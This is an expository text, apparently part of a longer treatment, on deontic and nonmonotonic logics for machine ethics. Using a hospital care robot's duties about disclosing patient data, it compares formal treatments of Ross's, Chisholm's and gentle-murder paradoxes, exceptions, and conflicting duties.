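P(p ∨ q) → (P p ∧ P q)

Standard deontic logic does not contain this principle. If the robot informs only the doctor in every ideal world, then P(p ∨ q) is true, but informing the pharmacist is forbidden. The obvious repair, adding the principle as an axiom, has unacceptable consequences. Suppose that disclosing a patient's data in an emergency (d) is permitted, and again let x be the deletion of the allergy record.

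1. P d, the permission to disclose.
2. P(d ∨ x), because an ideal world in which the robot discloses is also one in which it discloses or deletes.
3. P x, from line 2 by free choice.

Since x could be anything, if one act is permitted, every act is. A single obligation has the same effect, because principle D makes whatever is obligatory permitted. If the robot ought to notify the patient, it may do anything, including not notify the patient. But P¬n means that notifying is not obligatory, which contradicts the original obligation.

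Evans, Sergot and Stephenson use the free choice step in *Formalizing Kant's Rules* to show what is wrong with Ross's conclusion. One infers "post the letter or set fire to the school" from "post the letter", then "you may post the letter or set fire to the school", and finally "you may set fire to the school".

Blocking the step from P d to P(d ∨ x) does not solve the whole problem. "The robot discloses" is logically equivalent to "the robot discloses and deletes, or discloses and does not delete". If P applies equally to equivalent statements, free choice turns a permission to disclose into a permission to disclose and delete. Avoiding this requires a logic in which P can apply to one statement but not to an equivalent one. One recent candidate is the philosopher Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, which interprets a statement by the particular states that make it true instead of by the set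 of worlds where it is true. Deletion is then part of one of the states that make the longer statement true, but not part of what makes "the robot discloses" true.

Another approach, from logics of action, counts an act as permitted only if every way of doing it leads to an acceptable result. Free choice then holds, and P d no longer implies P(d ∨ x). However, hardly any everyday permission would meet this condition. For example, disclosing a record would be permitted only if every way of disclosing it were acceptable, including reading it aloud in the corridor.

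### Chisholm's puzzle on the ward

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once another obligation has been broken. Apologising for a broken promise is an example, and so is telling a patient about a leak of their data. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that a simple operator for obligation cannot represent such duties properly. His example concerned a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, but the puzzle has the same structure on a quiet ward, where there is no emergency to justify disclosure:

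- The ban: the robot ought not to disclose the patient's data.
- The duty of silence: it ought to be that, if the robot does not disclose, it sends no notice. (A notice about a leak that never happened would only frighten the patient.)
- The duty to notify: if the robot discloses, it ought to send notice.
- The breach: the robot discloses.

Nothing about this situation is contradictory, and none of the four sentences follows from the others. The most direct translation nevertheless produces a contradiction.

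1. O¬d, the ban.
2. O(¬d → ¬n), the duty of silence.
3. d → O n, the duty to notify.
4. d, the breach.
5. O¬d → O¬n, from line 2 by K and modus ponens.
6. O¬n, from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O n, from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
8. ¬O¬n, from line 7 by D and modus ponens.

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, so the robot could prove anything. Giving up principle D would make the set consistent, but lines 6 and 7 would still give the robot a duty to send notice and a duty not to. By inheritance, O¬n implies O(n → q) for any q, because ¬n → (n → q) is a truth of propositional logic. Principle K then lets the robot derive O q from O(n → q) and O n. Every act would be obligatory, and so would its omission, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

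The translation puts O in front of one conditional and inside the other, although both express conditional duties. Changing either to match the other removes the contradiction but makes a sentence redundant.

| Duty of silence | Duty to notify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬n) | d → O n | Contradiction |
| O(¬d → ¬n) | O(d → n) | The duty to notify follows from the ban |
| ¬d → O¬n | d → O n | The duty of silence follows from the breach |
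| ¬d → O¬n | O(d → n) | Both duties are redundant |

The hospital's instruction was first written as O(d → n). But if the robot never discloses in any ideal world, "if it discloses, it notifies" is automatically true in all of them, and so is "if it discloses, it deletes the allergy record". The ban alone therefore gives the robot both conditional duties. Neither has any practical effect after a leak, because O(d → n) and d do not together imply O n, so the robot can't derive that it should now tell the patient.

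Writing the duty of silence as ¬d → O¬n fails for a different reason. In propositional logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Once the robot has disclosed, ¬d is false, so ¬d → O¬n is true whether or not the hospital adopted that duty.

The third row of the table has another defect, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls the pragmatic oddity. The ban gives O¬d, and the breach gives O n. In standard deontic logic, these combine into O(¬d ∧ n). The robot therefore ought both to keep the data secret and to notify the patient of a disclosure, which is consistent but not what a hospital would want.

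### Gentle murder

In James Forrester's 1984 paradox, an act that breaches an obligation becomes obligatory. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Let k mean that Smith kills Jones, and g that he kills him gently.

1. O¬k, the ban on killing.
2. k → O(k ∧ g), the duty to kill gently if he kills.
3. k, the killing.
4. O(k ∧ g), from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.
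5. (k ∧ g) → k, a truth of propositional logic.
6. O k, from lines 4 and 5 by inheritance and modus ponens.

Smith ought to kill Jones, which contradicts line 1. A privacy rule can easily have the same form. If the hospital adds a rule that any robot disclosing data ought to disclose them only to the ward doctor, then a robot that is disclosing data can derive a duty to disclose them.

One reply is that the duty in line 2 concerns only how Smith kills, so the line should be k → O g, where g describes the manner alone. But it is unclear whether the manner can be separated from the act, since nobody can kill gently without killing. If g implies k, the derivation works as before.

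### Two ways to detach a duty

Behind both of these paradoxes lies a question about when a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one. Let O(q|p) mean "given p, q is obligatory". There are two tempting rules:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer O q.
- Deontic detachment: from O p and O(q|p), infer O q.

On the ward, factual detachment yields a duty to notify because the robot has disclosed, while deontic detachment yields a duty not to notify because the robot ought not to have disclosed. A logic that accepts both rules without restriction reproduces Chisholm's contradiction, and deontic logicians mostly disagree about which rule to keep.

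Those who keep factual detachment often replace → with a counterfactual conditional, so that the duty to notify becomes "if the robot were to disclose, it would be obligatory to notify". A counterfactual with a false "if" part is not automatically true, so the duty of silence is no longer redundant. Both duties can also have the same form without producing the contradiction. But the pragmatic oddity remains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Judith DeCew's objection that the truth of a condition isn't enough to detach a duty from it. If the robot is going to disclose but can still stop, it ought to stop, and then it ought not to send any notice. Logics of defeasible rules, whose conclusions give way to exceptions, can also favour factual detachment, but they risk treating a broken duty as an overridden one.

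### Ranked worlds

In 1969 the logician Bengt Hansson gave conditional obligation a meaning of its own. He ranked worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal ones. A dyadic obligation O(B|A) is true if B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. An unconditional obligation O B is O(B|⊤), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, so it depends on the best worlds overall. The four possible worlds on the ward might rank as follows.

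| Rank | Disclosure | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 (worst) | Yes | No |

The best world overall has no disclosure, so O(¬d|⊤) is true. The best world without disclosure has no notice, so O(¬n|¬d) is true. The best world with disclosure has notice, so O(n|d) is true. All three norms remain true if the robot discloses. They are also independent. Swapping the bottom two worlds, for instance, would make only O(n|d) false. Gentle murder causes no contradiction either, because the best world overall contains no killing and the best worlds with a killing contain a gentle one.

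This camp has to give up factual detachment, the inference from O(n|d) and d to O n. Even after the robot has disclosed, the best world overall is still the one with no disclosure and no notice, so the robot's unconditional duties still include O¬n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this camp to explain the use of a conditional duty that one can never detach from its condition.

A common answer is to allow detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it. Once the data have left the hospital, the robot compares only the worlds that are still possible. The leak has happened in all of them, and in the best ones the robot gives notice, so it ought to notify. But none of these worlds complies with the ban, so the ban is no longer one of the robot's duties. A program that must later report the breach needs a separate record of the duties that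 held before the leak.

Hansson's definition does not resolve Ross's paradox. If someone posts the letter in all the best worlds, they post it or burn it in all those worlds, so an obligation to post it still implies an obligation to post it or burn it. More strangely, the definition makes O(A|A) always true, since A holds in all the best worlds where A holds. It therefore implies that, given that Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill Jones.

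### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to keep a record of the ideal while still telling an agent what to do after a breach. Their logic, which Lavanya Singh later used to automate Kant's universal law test, has a dyadic operator and two kinds of unconditional obligation. Oᵢ stands for an ideal obligation and Oₐ for an actual one. They differ in which facts count as fixed:

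- Oₐ B follows from O(B|A) if A is fixed given what the agents have decided, and B and ¬B are both still possible given those decisions.
- Oᵢ B follows from O(B|A) if A is fixed whatever the agents decide, and B and ¬B are both possible under some decision.

Suppose the robot has decided to disclose the data but could have decided otherwise, and it can still choose whether to send notice. In this system, one can derive Oᵢ(¬d ∧ ¬n), which means that the robot ideally ought to keep the data secret and send no notice, and Oₐ n, which means that it actually ought to send notice. These duties do not contradict each other because they use different operators, and the pragmatic oddity does not arise. The gentle murderer also has no actual duty to kill. An actual obligation requires both options to be open, and once he has decided to kill, not killing is no longer possible given that decision.

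The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a serious objection to this solution. If actual obligations are the ones that guide action, an agent can get rid of a duty by deciding to break it. Once the robot has decided to disclose, its actual duty is to send notice, although it could still change its mind and say nothing. By treating its own plan as a fixed fact, the robot would in effect excuse itself from the ban. If a designer instead counts the disclosure as fixed only when no decision could prevent it, the two kinds of fixed fact become the same, and so do the two kinds of obligation.

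### How unrelated duties get in

A separate difficulty lies in the conditions that Carmo and Jones place on O(B|A). In their models, each context has a set of statements that are obligatory in it. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, shows that three of these conditions clash:

- Equivalence in context: if two statements amount to the same thing within a context, then either both are obligatory there or neither is.
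- Widening: if Y is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory either to be outside the first context or to make Y true.
- Narrowing: an obligation survives in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it.

Let x again be the deletion of the allergy record, and suppose that the robot could choose disclosure, deletion, both or neither. The proof starts from the ban alone.

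1. In general, the robot ought not to disclose.
2. In the narrower context where it does not both disclose and delete, it ought not to disclose (narrowing).
3. In general, the robot ought either not to disclose, or to disclose and delete (widening).
4. In the context where it discloses, it still ought to satisfy this either/or, since it can do so by deleting (narrowing).
5. In that context, satisfying the either/or amounts to deleting, so the robot ought to delete (equivalence).

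It follows that a robot that has leaked a patient's data ought to delete the patient's allergy record. The proof works for any x, so the robot also ought not to delete it. Kjos-Hanssen calls the result "patently absurd". Carmo and Jones had weakened another condition, on combining obligations, in response to an earlier version of the argument, but this proof doesn't use that condition.

*Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) had already criticised the widening condition. Suppose that when someone waters the plants, they ought to water them and post the letter. The condition then implies that in a wider context they ought either to do both or not to water the plants. This is a form of Ross's paradox, because they can fulfil this duty by not watering the plants.

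Kjos-Hanssen suggests that the conditions mix two ideas of obligation, both based on the ideal worlds in a context. On one view, anything true in all of those worlds is obligatory. This is close to Hansson's approach and fits widening, but it allows Ross's paradox and requires a weaker narrowing condition. On the other view, only the statement that exactly picks out the ideal worlds is obligatory. This fits narrowing and avoids Ross's paradox. But then, even if the robot ought to "neither disclose nor notify", it does not follow that it ought not to disclose.

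Carmo and Jones revised their system again in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) finds a milder fault in the new version. Suppose a student's grade ought to be A if it is A or B, and ought to be C if it is C or D. By equivalence in context, the grade ought to be "A or C" in both cases. Under another condition, an obligation that holds in two contexts also holds in their union, so the grade ought to be A or C if it is anything from A to D. Now suppose the student can't get an A. By narrowing, the grade still ought to be A or C, so the student ought to get a C rather than a B.

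The same argument would apply to a robot choosing among four treatments if its norms compared the best with the second-best and the third-best with the worst. If the best treatment ran out, the robot would have to choose the third-best.

Kjos-Hanssen also classifies every finite model of the strongest 1997 version, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. Some models contain no obligations, and some contain only trivial ones that nobody could break. Every other model has exactly one forbidden world, and its only real obligation is to avoid that world. None of these models can contain even the ward's ban on disclosure, because the ban rules out two of the ward's four worlds, one with notice and one without.

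### Norms without truth values

All the logics so far treat "the robot ought to notify the patient" as a statement that is true or false at a world, but an instruction such as "Notify the patient!" is neither true nor false. This leads to a dilemma named after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen. In a valid inference, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, so commands should not be able to serve as premises or conclusions, yet they seem to. If someone orders you to burn all the books in the library, and the *Critique of Pure Reason* is one of them, it follows that you are to burn the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

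A common reply is to distinguish a norm from a statement about a norm. The statement "The hospital's rules require the robot to notify the patient" is true or false, so ordinary logic can handle it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this distinction does not explain how a set of rules comes to require anything. For example, it leaves open whether rules that require each of two acts also require doing both together.

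David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000 to address this problem directly. A norm is a pair (a, x), meaning "given a, x is to be the case", and it has no truth value. The program takes the facts as input and finds every norm whose condition follows from them. The obligations are the results of those norms and whatever follows logically from those results.

On the ward, the norms are (⊤, ¬d), (¬d, ¬n) and (d, n), and the input is d. The ban and the duty to notify both apply, so the output contains ¬d and n, which is the pragmatic oddity again. In a stronger version, the program feeds its results back in as input. Then ¬d triggers the duty not to notify, and the output contains both n and ¬n.

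Makinson and van der Torre therefore added a constraint in 2001. The program keeps only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. The ban requires ¬d, which conflicts with the input d, so the program sets it aside. The other two norms yield just n, so the robot ought to notify the patient. This gives factual detachment without the contradiction, but the ban is no longer among the robot's current obligations, as was the case with settled facts.

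In the gentle murder case, the same procedure sets aside the ban on killing and outputs "kill gently". Since the output includes its logical consequences, it also contains "kill". Ross's paradox remains for the same reason. Obligations are also hard to combine with other operators, because they are outputs rather than statements in the language. It is unclear how to write "the nurse believes that the robot ought to notify the patient", or how to interpret a permission to impose an obligation.

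### Kant's rules as commands and permissions

Evans and colleagues developed a relative of input/output logic to formalise the rules by which, on their reading of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, the mind turns sensations into experience of a world. These rules relate acts, which have no truth values. The judgement "All humans are mortal" is the rule "if you count something as human, also count it as mortal!", and "Some humans are uneducated" is the permission "if you count something as human, feel free to count it as uneducated!" Evans and colleagues leave Kant's moral rules to future work, but they test the logic on some of the standard paradoxes of obligation.

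The system comes in three stages. KL1 has conditional commands and permissions, KL2 adds negation, and KL3 adds variables and quantifiers, which allow rules about every x. A command has the form p ⇒ q, "if you are doing p, do q!", and a permission has the form p ⇢ q, "if you are doing p, feel free to do q!" The program starts from what the agent is already doing, adds acts that the rules command or permit, and lists as acceptable each package of acts that satisfies all the commands.

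Suppose a robot that discloses data must phone the patient or write to them, and that if it phones, it must log the call. Given that it discloses, there are three acceptable packages:

- disclose, phone and log the call
- disclose and write
- disclose, phone, write and log the call

KL1 avoids Ross's paradox because it has no rule for adding an alternative to a command. One can't infer "post the letter or burn it!" from "post the letter!" If one could, a package containing both posting and burning would become acceptable, although no one had given a rule about burning. Evans and colleagues trace this restriction to Kant's view that a movement counts as an action only if it falls under a rule the agent has adopted.

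KL1 can then accept free choice. From "feel free to phone or write!" one may infer "feel free to phone!", but not "feel free to phone or delete the record!" Permissions also do not always chain. If visitors to the south of France may enter a naturist resort, and people in a naturist resort may undress, it does not follow that visitors to the south of France may undress.

KL1 has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. It represents the ban on disclosure as d ⇒ ⊥, where ⊥ marks something that no package can satisfy. Any package must include what the robot is already doing, so once the robot discloses, no package is acceptable, even if there is also a command d ⇒ n to notify the patient. KL1 also allows p ⇒ q to be inferred from p ⇒ ⊥ for any q, so the ban alone implies "if you are disclosing, delete the allergy record!" This absurdity, which Kjos-Hanssen also found in Carmo and Jones's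 logic, matters less in a theory of perception than it would for a robot in a hospital.

KL1 also resolves some conflicts without warning. If one rule commands an act and another permits the opposite, the command takes precedence and the rules count as consistent. That may suit a robot that has to act, but a designer who relied on consistency checks to find conflicting instructions would miss such conflicts.

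All three systems run as computer programs. Evans and colleagues prove that KL1's inference rules are sound, meaning that they yield only rules that follow. They conjecture that the inference rules are also complete, meaning that they yield every rule that follows. Tests on about 100,000 random samples produced no counterexample.

### Which paradoxes remain

None of these repairs handles every case.

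| Repair | Ross | Gentle murder | Chisholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting inheritance | Solved | Solved | Contradiction remains |
| Hansson's ranked worlds | Remains | No contradiction, but killing is obligatory given killing | Solved, without free use of factual detachment |
| Carmo and Jones | A version remains | No actual duty to kill | Solved, but some versions add unwanted duties |
| Input/output logic with the consistency constraint | Remains | No contradiction, but the output includes killing | Solved, but the ban drops out |
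| KL1 to KL3 | Solved | No acceptable package after the breach | No acceptable package after the breach |

Logicians disagree about whether the first column matters, since some think Ross's conclusion is harmless. Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder to dismiss, because people and machines do break rules and then need to know what to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that different versions of the puzzle may need different solutions.

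In a 2000 book review quoted by Kjos-Hanssen, the legal theorist Jaap Hage suggested why the problem has lasted. Deontic logic is used both to describe what would ideally be the case and to work out what to do in the real world, and Hage thought these uses were hard to reconcile in one logic unless separate parts of it handled them. A care robot that has leaked a patient's data needs both uses to report the breach correctly, as a failure of its duty to keep the data secret, and to conclude that it should now tell the patient.

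## Exceptions and conflicts between principles

A robot that leaks a patient's data breaks the ban on disclosure, but disclosing the data in an emergency should not count as wrong. Suppose the hospital, which so far only permits emergency disclosure, adds a norm that requires it and states the ban simply as "never disclose a patient's data". Any nurse would read the new norm as an exception to the ban, but in standard deontic logic the two norms contradict each other as soon as an emergency occurs.

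1. O¬d, the ban.
2. e → O d, the duty to disclose in an emergency.
3. e, the emergency.
4. O d, from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.
5. ¬O¬d, from line 4 by principle D.

Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other, so the robot can prove anything, including a duty to delete the patient's allergy record.

Writing the exception into the ban, as ¬e → O¬d, covers only one case. Hospitals also disclose data when the patient consents, when a court orders it, or when the patient has a disease that doctors must report, and there may always be further exceptions to add. Each addition makes the ban harder to use, because in classical logic the robot can conclude that disclosure is forbidden only after proving that none of the exceptions applies. Even when there is no emergency, it would have to prove that no court had issued an order.

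*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) gives an example of a missing exception. Personal software agents called "elves", presented at a 2006 symposium, managed people's diaries and travel, and one of them phoned its owner at 3 a.m. to report that a 10 o'clock flight would be late. SLEEC rules, a format for a robot's social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, use the word "unless" to add exceptions, but someone still has to think of each one.

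### Reiter's default rules

Nonmonotonic logics let a program draw a conclusion now and withdraw it when it learns more. Negation as failure is one way to do this. Another is default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced at the end of the 1970s. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has the form

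a : b / g

and means "if a is proved, and b is consistent with everything concluded, conclude g". The middle part, b, is called the justification. In the rules for the ward, d now means that the robot is to disclose the data, and ¬d that it is to keep them secret. ⊤ is again a statement that is always true.

- The ban: ⊤ : ¬d / ¬d
- The emergency duty: e : d / d

A program looks for an extension, a set of conclusions that the facts and defaults support and that no further default can add to. Without an emergency, only the ban applies, and the single extension contains ¬d. In an emergency, there are two extensions. If the program applies the ban first, d is no longer consistent with its conclusions, so it cannot apply the emergency duty. If it applies the emergency duty first, it cannot apply the ban. This removes the contradiction but does not settle what the robot should do.

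To make the emergency duty an exception, the designer adds ¬e to the justification of the ban:

⊤ : ¬d ∧ ¬e / ¬d

In an emergency, ¬e is inconsistent with the facts, which blocks the ban and leaves one extension, containing d. At other times the robot may assume without proof that there is no emergency. The robot therefore no longer has to rule out every exception, which was one of the two difficulties with the classical list, but the designer still has to list the exceptions.

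The repair removes the guarantee that an extension exists. That guarantee holds when every default has a justification identical to its conclusion. The repaired ban no longer has this form, so a set of such rules may have no extension. The simplest default that causes this is ⊤ : ¬d / d, "if keeping the data secret is consistent, disclose them". Applying the rule contradicts its justification, but if the rule is not applied, the justification holds and the rule should have been applied. A long list of exceptions to exceptions can contain the same loop by accident.

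### Horty's ranked reasons

The philosopher John Horty treats a default as a reason for doing something and ranks the reasons. His *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) builds a general theory of reasons on this idea. In the theory's basic version, a problem consists of a set of facts, a set of default rules and a priority order on the rules. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adopt this version for artificial agents.

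The care robot needs three rules. Here X ⇒ Y means that X is a reason for Y.

- Secrecy: ⊤ ⇒ ¬d
- Emergency: e ⇒ d
- Notice: d ⇒ n

The emergency rule has priority over the secrecy rule. To find out what the robot ought to do, a program picks a set S of rules to act on and sorts the rules as follows.

- Triggered rules have a premise that follows from the facts and the conclusions of S.
- Conflicted rules have a conclusion that the facts and the conclusions of S contradict.
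- Defeated rules have a conclusion that contradicts the conclusion of a triggered rule with higher priority.
- Binding rules are triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set of rules S is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given S. The full definition also excludes rules that support each other in a circle. The robot ought to do what the rules in a stable set recommend.

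On a quiet ward, the facts do not include e, so the emergency rule is not triggered. Nothing implies d, so the notice rule is not triggered either. The only stable set contains just the secrecy rule, so the robot keeps the data secret.

Suppose there is an emergency, and let S contain the emergency rule and the notice rule. The fact e triggers the emergency rule, whose conclusion d triggers the notice rule. The secrecy rule is also triggered, since its premise is always true, but the emergency rule defeats it. The binding rules are therefore exactly those in S, and the robot ought to disclose the data and notify the patient. The set containing only the secrecy rule is not stable, because the emergency rule defeats the secrecy rule.

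Now suppose that when Adams came into hospital, he signed a form refusing any disclosure of his data. Let r stand for his refusal. The hospital has a duty to honour it, which adds another rule:

- Refusal: r ⇒ ¬d

If Adams has a heart attack, both e and r are true. If the hospital hasn't ranked the emergency and refusal rules, there are two stable sets. One contains the emergency and notice rules, and the other contains only the refusal rule. If the hospital ranks refusal above emergency, only the second set is stable and the robot stays silent. If it ranks emergency above refusal, the robot discloses the data. The hospital can use the logic to work out the consequences of either ranking, but not to choose between them.

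### Where the priorities come from

Sometimes the rules themselves suggest a ranking. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), you ought not to kill Fido if Fido is a dog, but you ought to kill Fido if Fido is a dog and is attacking a child. The second rule is more specific because it applies in only some of the cases the first rule covers, and most people would give it precedence. Lawyers similarly prefer specific laws to general ones, later laws to earlier ones, and laws from a higher authority to laws from a lower one.

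Specificity explains why the emergency rule outranks a ban that always applies. It doesn't establish whether the emergency or the refusal takes priority, because many patients have emergencies without having refused disclosure, and vice versa.

A fixed ranking may also not suit every patient. Adams may have signed the form to keep his relatives from learning his diagnosis, without considering heart attacks. Another patient may have foreseen this emergency and refused anyway. Horty therefore extends the theory so that default rules can also establish priorities. One rule might rank refusal higher if the patient foresaw the emergency, and another might rank it lower if the patient was confused when signing. If a confused patient did foresee the emergency, for instance, these rules conflict and need priorities of their own.

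The basic theory also compares reasons one pair at a time, so a strong reason defeats each weaker reason that opposes it, however many there are. ETHAN's ranking of principles has a similar limitation.

A priority lets one reason outweigh another, but a fact can also remove a reason without supporting the opposite conclusion. The heart monitor's alarm is a reason to believe there is an emergency. If the robot learns that the monitor is broken, the alarm is no longer a reason to believe anything about the patient, who may still be having a heart attack. Horty calls this undercutting and represents it with rules that exclude other rules from consideration.

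### Defeasible deontic logic

Horty's basic system wrongly drops a duty once the robot has violated it, just as if a stronger duty had overridden it. Suppose the robot has leaked the data on a quiet ward, so that d is a fact. The conclusion of the secrecy rule contradicts this fact, so the rule becomes conflicted and the ban is no longer among the robot's duties.

Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues have developed largely for legal reasoning, avoids this by keeping obligations apart from facts. The conclusion of the ban is O¬d, which is compatible with the fact d. Together they record a violation. The logic also has a symbol for duties that take over after a violation. The rule

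⊤ ⇒ ¬d ⊗ n

means "do not disclose, and if you violate that, notify". After the leak, the program derives both O¬d and O n. The hospital also wants notice after a lawful emergency disclosure, which violates nothing, so for that case it needs a separate rule.

To prove that p is obligatory, the program must find an applicable rule for p. It must also show, for each rule for ¬p, that the rule does not apply or that a stronger applicable rule for p overrides it. In an emergency, the emergency rule overrides the ban, so the robot derives a duty to disclose.

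These logics also contain "defeaters", rules that can block a conclusion but never establish one. A defeater suits the hospital's original exception, which permitted emergency disclosure without requiring it. In an emergency, it would stop the program from deriving the ban but would not create a duty to disclose.

When Adams refuses and neither rule outranks the other, the emergency rule and the refusal rule block each other, so the program derives neither a duty to disclose nor a duty to keep silent. This is cautious in one sense, since the program draws no conclusion that its rules don't support. But if the designer adds the default that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, the robot may either disclose the data or keep silent, although there are strong reasons on both sides.

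### Answer set programming

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that many researchers have built ethical machines with logic programming, meaning Prolog and its relatives. One relative is answer set programming, which comes with efficient general-purpose solvers. Its rules can contain both ordinary negation, ¬p, and negation as failure, written "not p". Two rules are enough for the ward's ban and its exception:

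- disclose ← emergency
- ¬disclose ← not emergency

The arrow points from the condition to the conclusion. A solver returns answer sets, which are possible overall results where the rules support every statement. Here there is only one answer set, and it contains "disclose" if "emergency" is among the facts and "¬disclose" otherwise.

Ganascia used this method to model an eighteenth-century dispute about lying. Immanuel Kant held that one must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. The writer Benjamin Constant objected that people owe the truth only to those who deserve it. In one program, Ganascia described both lying and murder as bad and made truth-telling lead to the friend's murder. The speaker told the truth in half of the answer sets and lied in the other half. Adding the statement that a lie is better than a murder removed every answer set in which the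 speaker told the truth. Ganascia remarks that the program contained no justification for this preference and that someone had to add it by hand.

The program for Constant's view has a general principle, to tell the truth, and a more specific one for people who do not deserve the truth. Every answer set now contains the lie. Ganascia presents this result as needing no explicit preference for lying over denouncing a friend. But the rule for who deserves the truth depends on whether the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie, so the program still compares murder with lying, now in the definition of "deserve" instead of in the choice of action.

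*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) puts several moral theories into one answer set program. The framework describes events and causes separately from values, so a designer can swap one theory for another without rewriting the case. In most of the theories, an action counts as permissible unless the program shows that it is impermissible.

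One test case for the framework is a doctor with three experimental treatments. Of 100 patients, treatment Alpha would cure 15 and kill 20, Beta would cure 30 and kill 25, and Gamma would cure 50 and kill 30. With Gamma, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The doctor's idea of what is good is either helpfulness, which curing patients shows and killing them violates, or respect for the right to life. Four of the eight principles gave these results.

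| Principle | Treatments permitted if the good is helpfulness | Treatments permitted if the good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| The benefits must not be smaller than the costs | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Choose the action with the best consequences overall | Gamma | Alpha |
| Never cause a death | None | None |

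The third row changes because of the patients whom the treatment neither cures nor kills. Under helpfulness they count for nothing, so Gamma scores highest with 50 − 30 = 20. Under the right to life, everyone who survives counts in favour, so Alpha scores highest with 80 − 20 = 60, against 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. A designer who has chosen to maximise good consequences must still decide how to count these patients.

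Berreby and colleagues limit their framework to assessing actions and do not specify how an agent should use the assessments. When the ethical theories disagree, the program shows the disagreement but does not resolve it.

### Exceptions, overridden duties and dilemmas

Three situations look alike when two rules recommend opposite acts.

An exception means the rule does not apply. If Adams asks the robot to read out his test results, the robot has no duty to keep them secret from him, so it need not apologise for reading them.

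An overridden duty still applies, but a stronger one outweighs it. Suppose the robot has promised Adams that it will phone his daughter at noon, but another patient falls just then. The robot should help the patient who fell, but it still owes Adams an explanation and a late phone call. The ban on disclosure is probably also overridden in an emergency, because the hospital requires the robot to notify the patient even after a lawful disclosure, which suggests that the patient's interest in privacy still counts.

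In a dilemma, neither duty is stronger, as when two patients fall at the same moment, equally badly hurt, and the robot can lift only one. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier use the term "ethical dilemma" more broadly, for any situation in which every possible decision overrides one of the agent's principles. Their definition would include the promised phone call, even though most people know what the robot should do in that case.

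Standard deontic logic cannot consistently represent the robot's conflicting duties to the two patients. If the robot ought to help one and ought to help the other, principle K and necessitation imply that it ought to help both. Since it can't help both, it ought not to help both, which contradicts principle D. The nonmonotonic systems stay consistent but differ in how they handle the three situations.

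| System | Exception | Overridden duty | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiter's default logic | An unmet justification blocks the rule | Looks the same as an exception | Several extensions |
| Horty's ranked reasons | Another rule excludes the rule | The rule is triggered but defeated | Several stable sets |
| Defeasible deontic logic | A defeater or a stronger rule blocks the rule | A stronger rule beats the rule | No obligation either way |
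| Answer set programming | A "not" condition fails | An added preference removes some answer sets | Several answer sets, or none if both duties are hard constraints |

Horty's system separates the first two situations most clearly. A program can list the rules that are triggered but defeated, leaving out excluded rules, and the robot can use this list to decide whom it owes an explanation.

Horty develops two ways to interpret a case with several stable sets. On the first, the robot ought to do whatever at least one stable set recommends. It then ought to help the first patient and also ought to help the second, so it will fail in a duty whatever it does. On the second, it ought to do only what every stable set supports, so its duty is to help one patient or the other, which it can fulfil completely. Philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas favour the first reading, but the second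 is more practical for a designer who has to judge whether the robot acted correctly.

### Learning the ranking from judged cases

The idea that a duty can apply and still be overridden comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter paradox). In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross described "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and not harming others. A prima facie duty is what someone ought to do if no other duty conflicts with it. Ross gave no general ranking of these duties, so when they conflict, people have to judge the particular case. He compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to the observations on which natural science rests.

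The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to extract a ranking from such judgements. Their medical adviser, which would have a nurse try again with a patient who refused an antibiotic, used three duties:

- non-maleficence, the duty not to harm the patient
- beneficence, the duty to benefit the patient
- respect for the patient's autonomy

The Andersons scored how far each option satisfied or violated each duty, and took the right answer from experts in biomedical ethics. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, illustrate the method with a patient who does not want to take a medicine at the prescribed time. The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable. A machine can notify the overseer or not, and the scores might be:

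| Option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Notifying gains 2 points of beneficence and loses 4 of autonomy. The experts answered "don't notify", so the program learns that this gain does not justify this loss.

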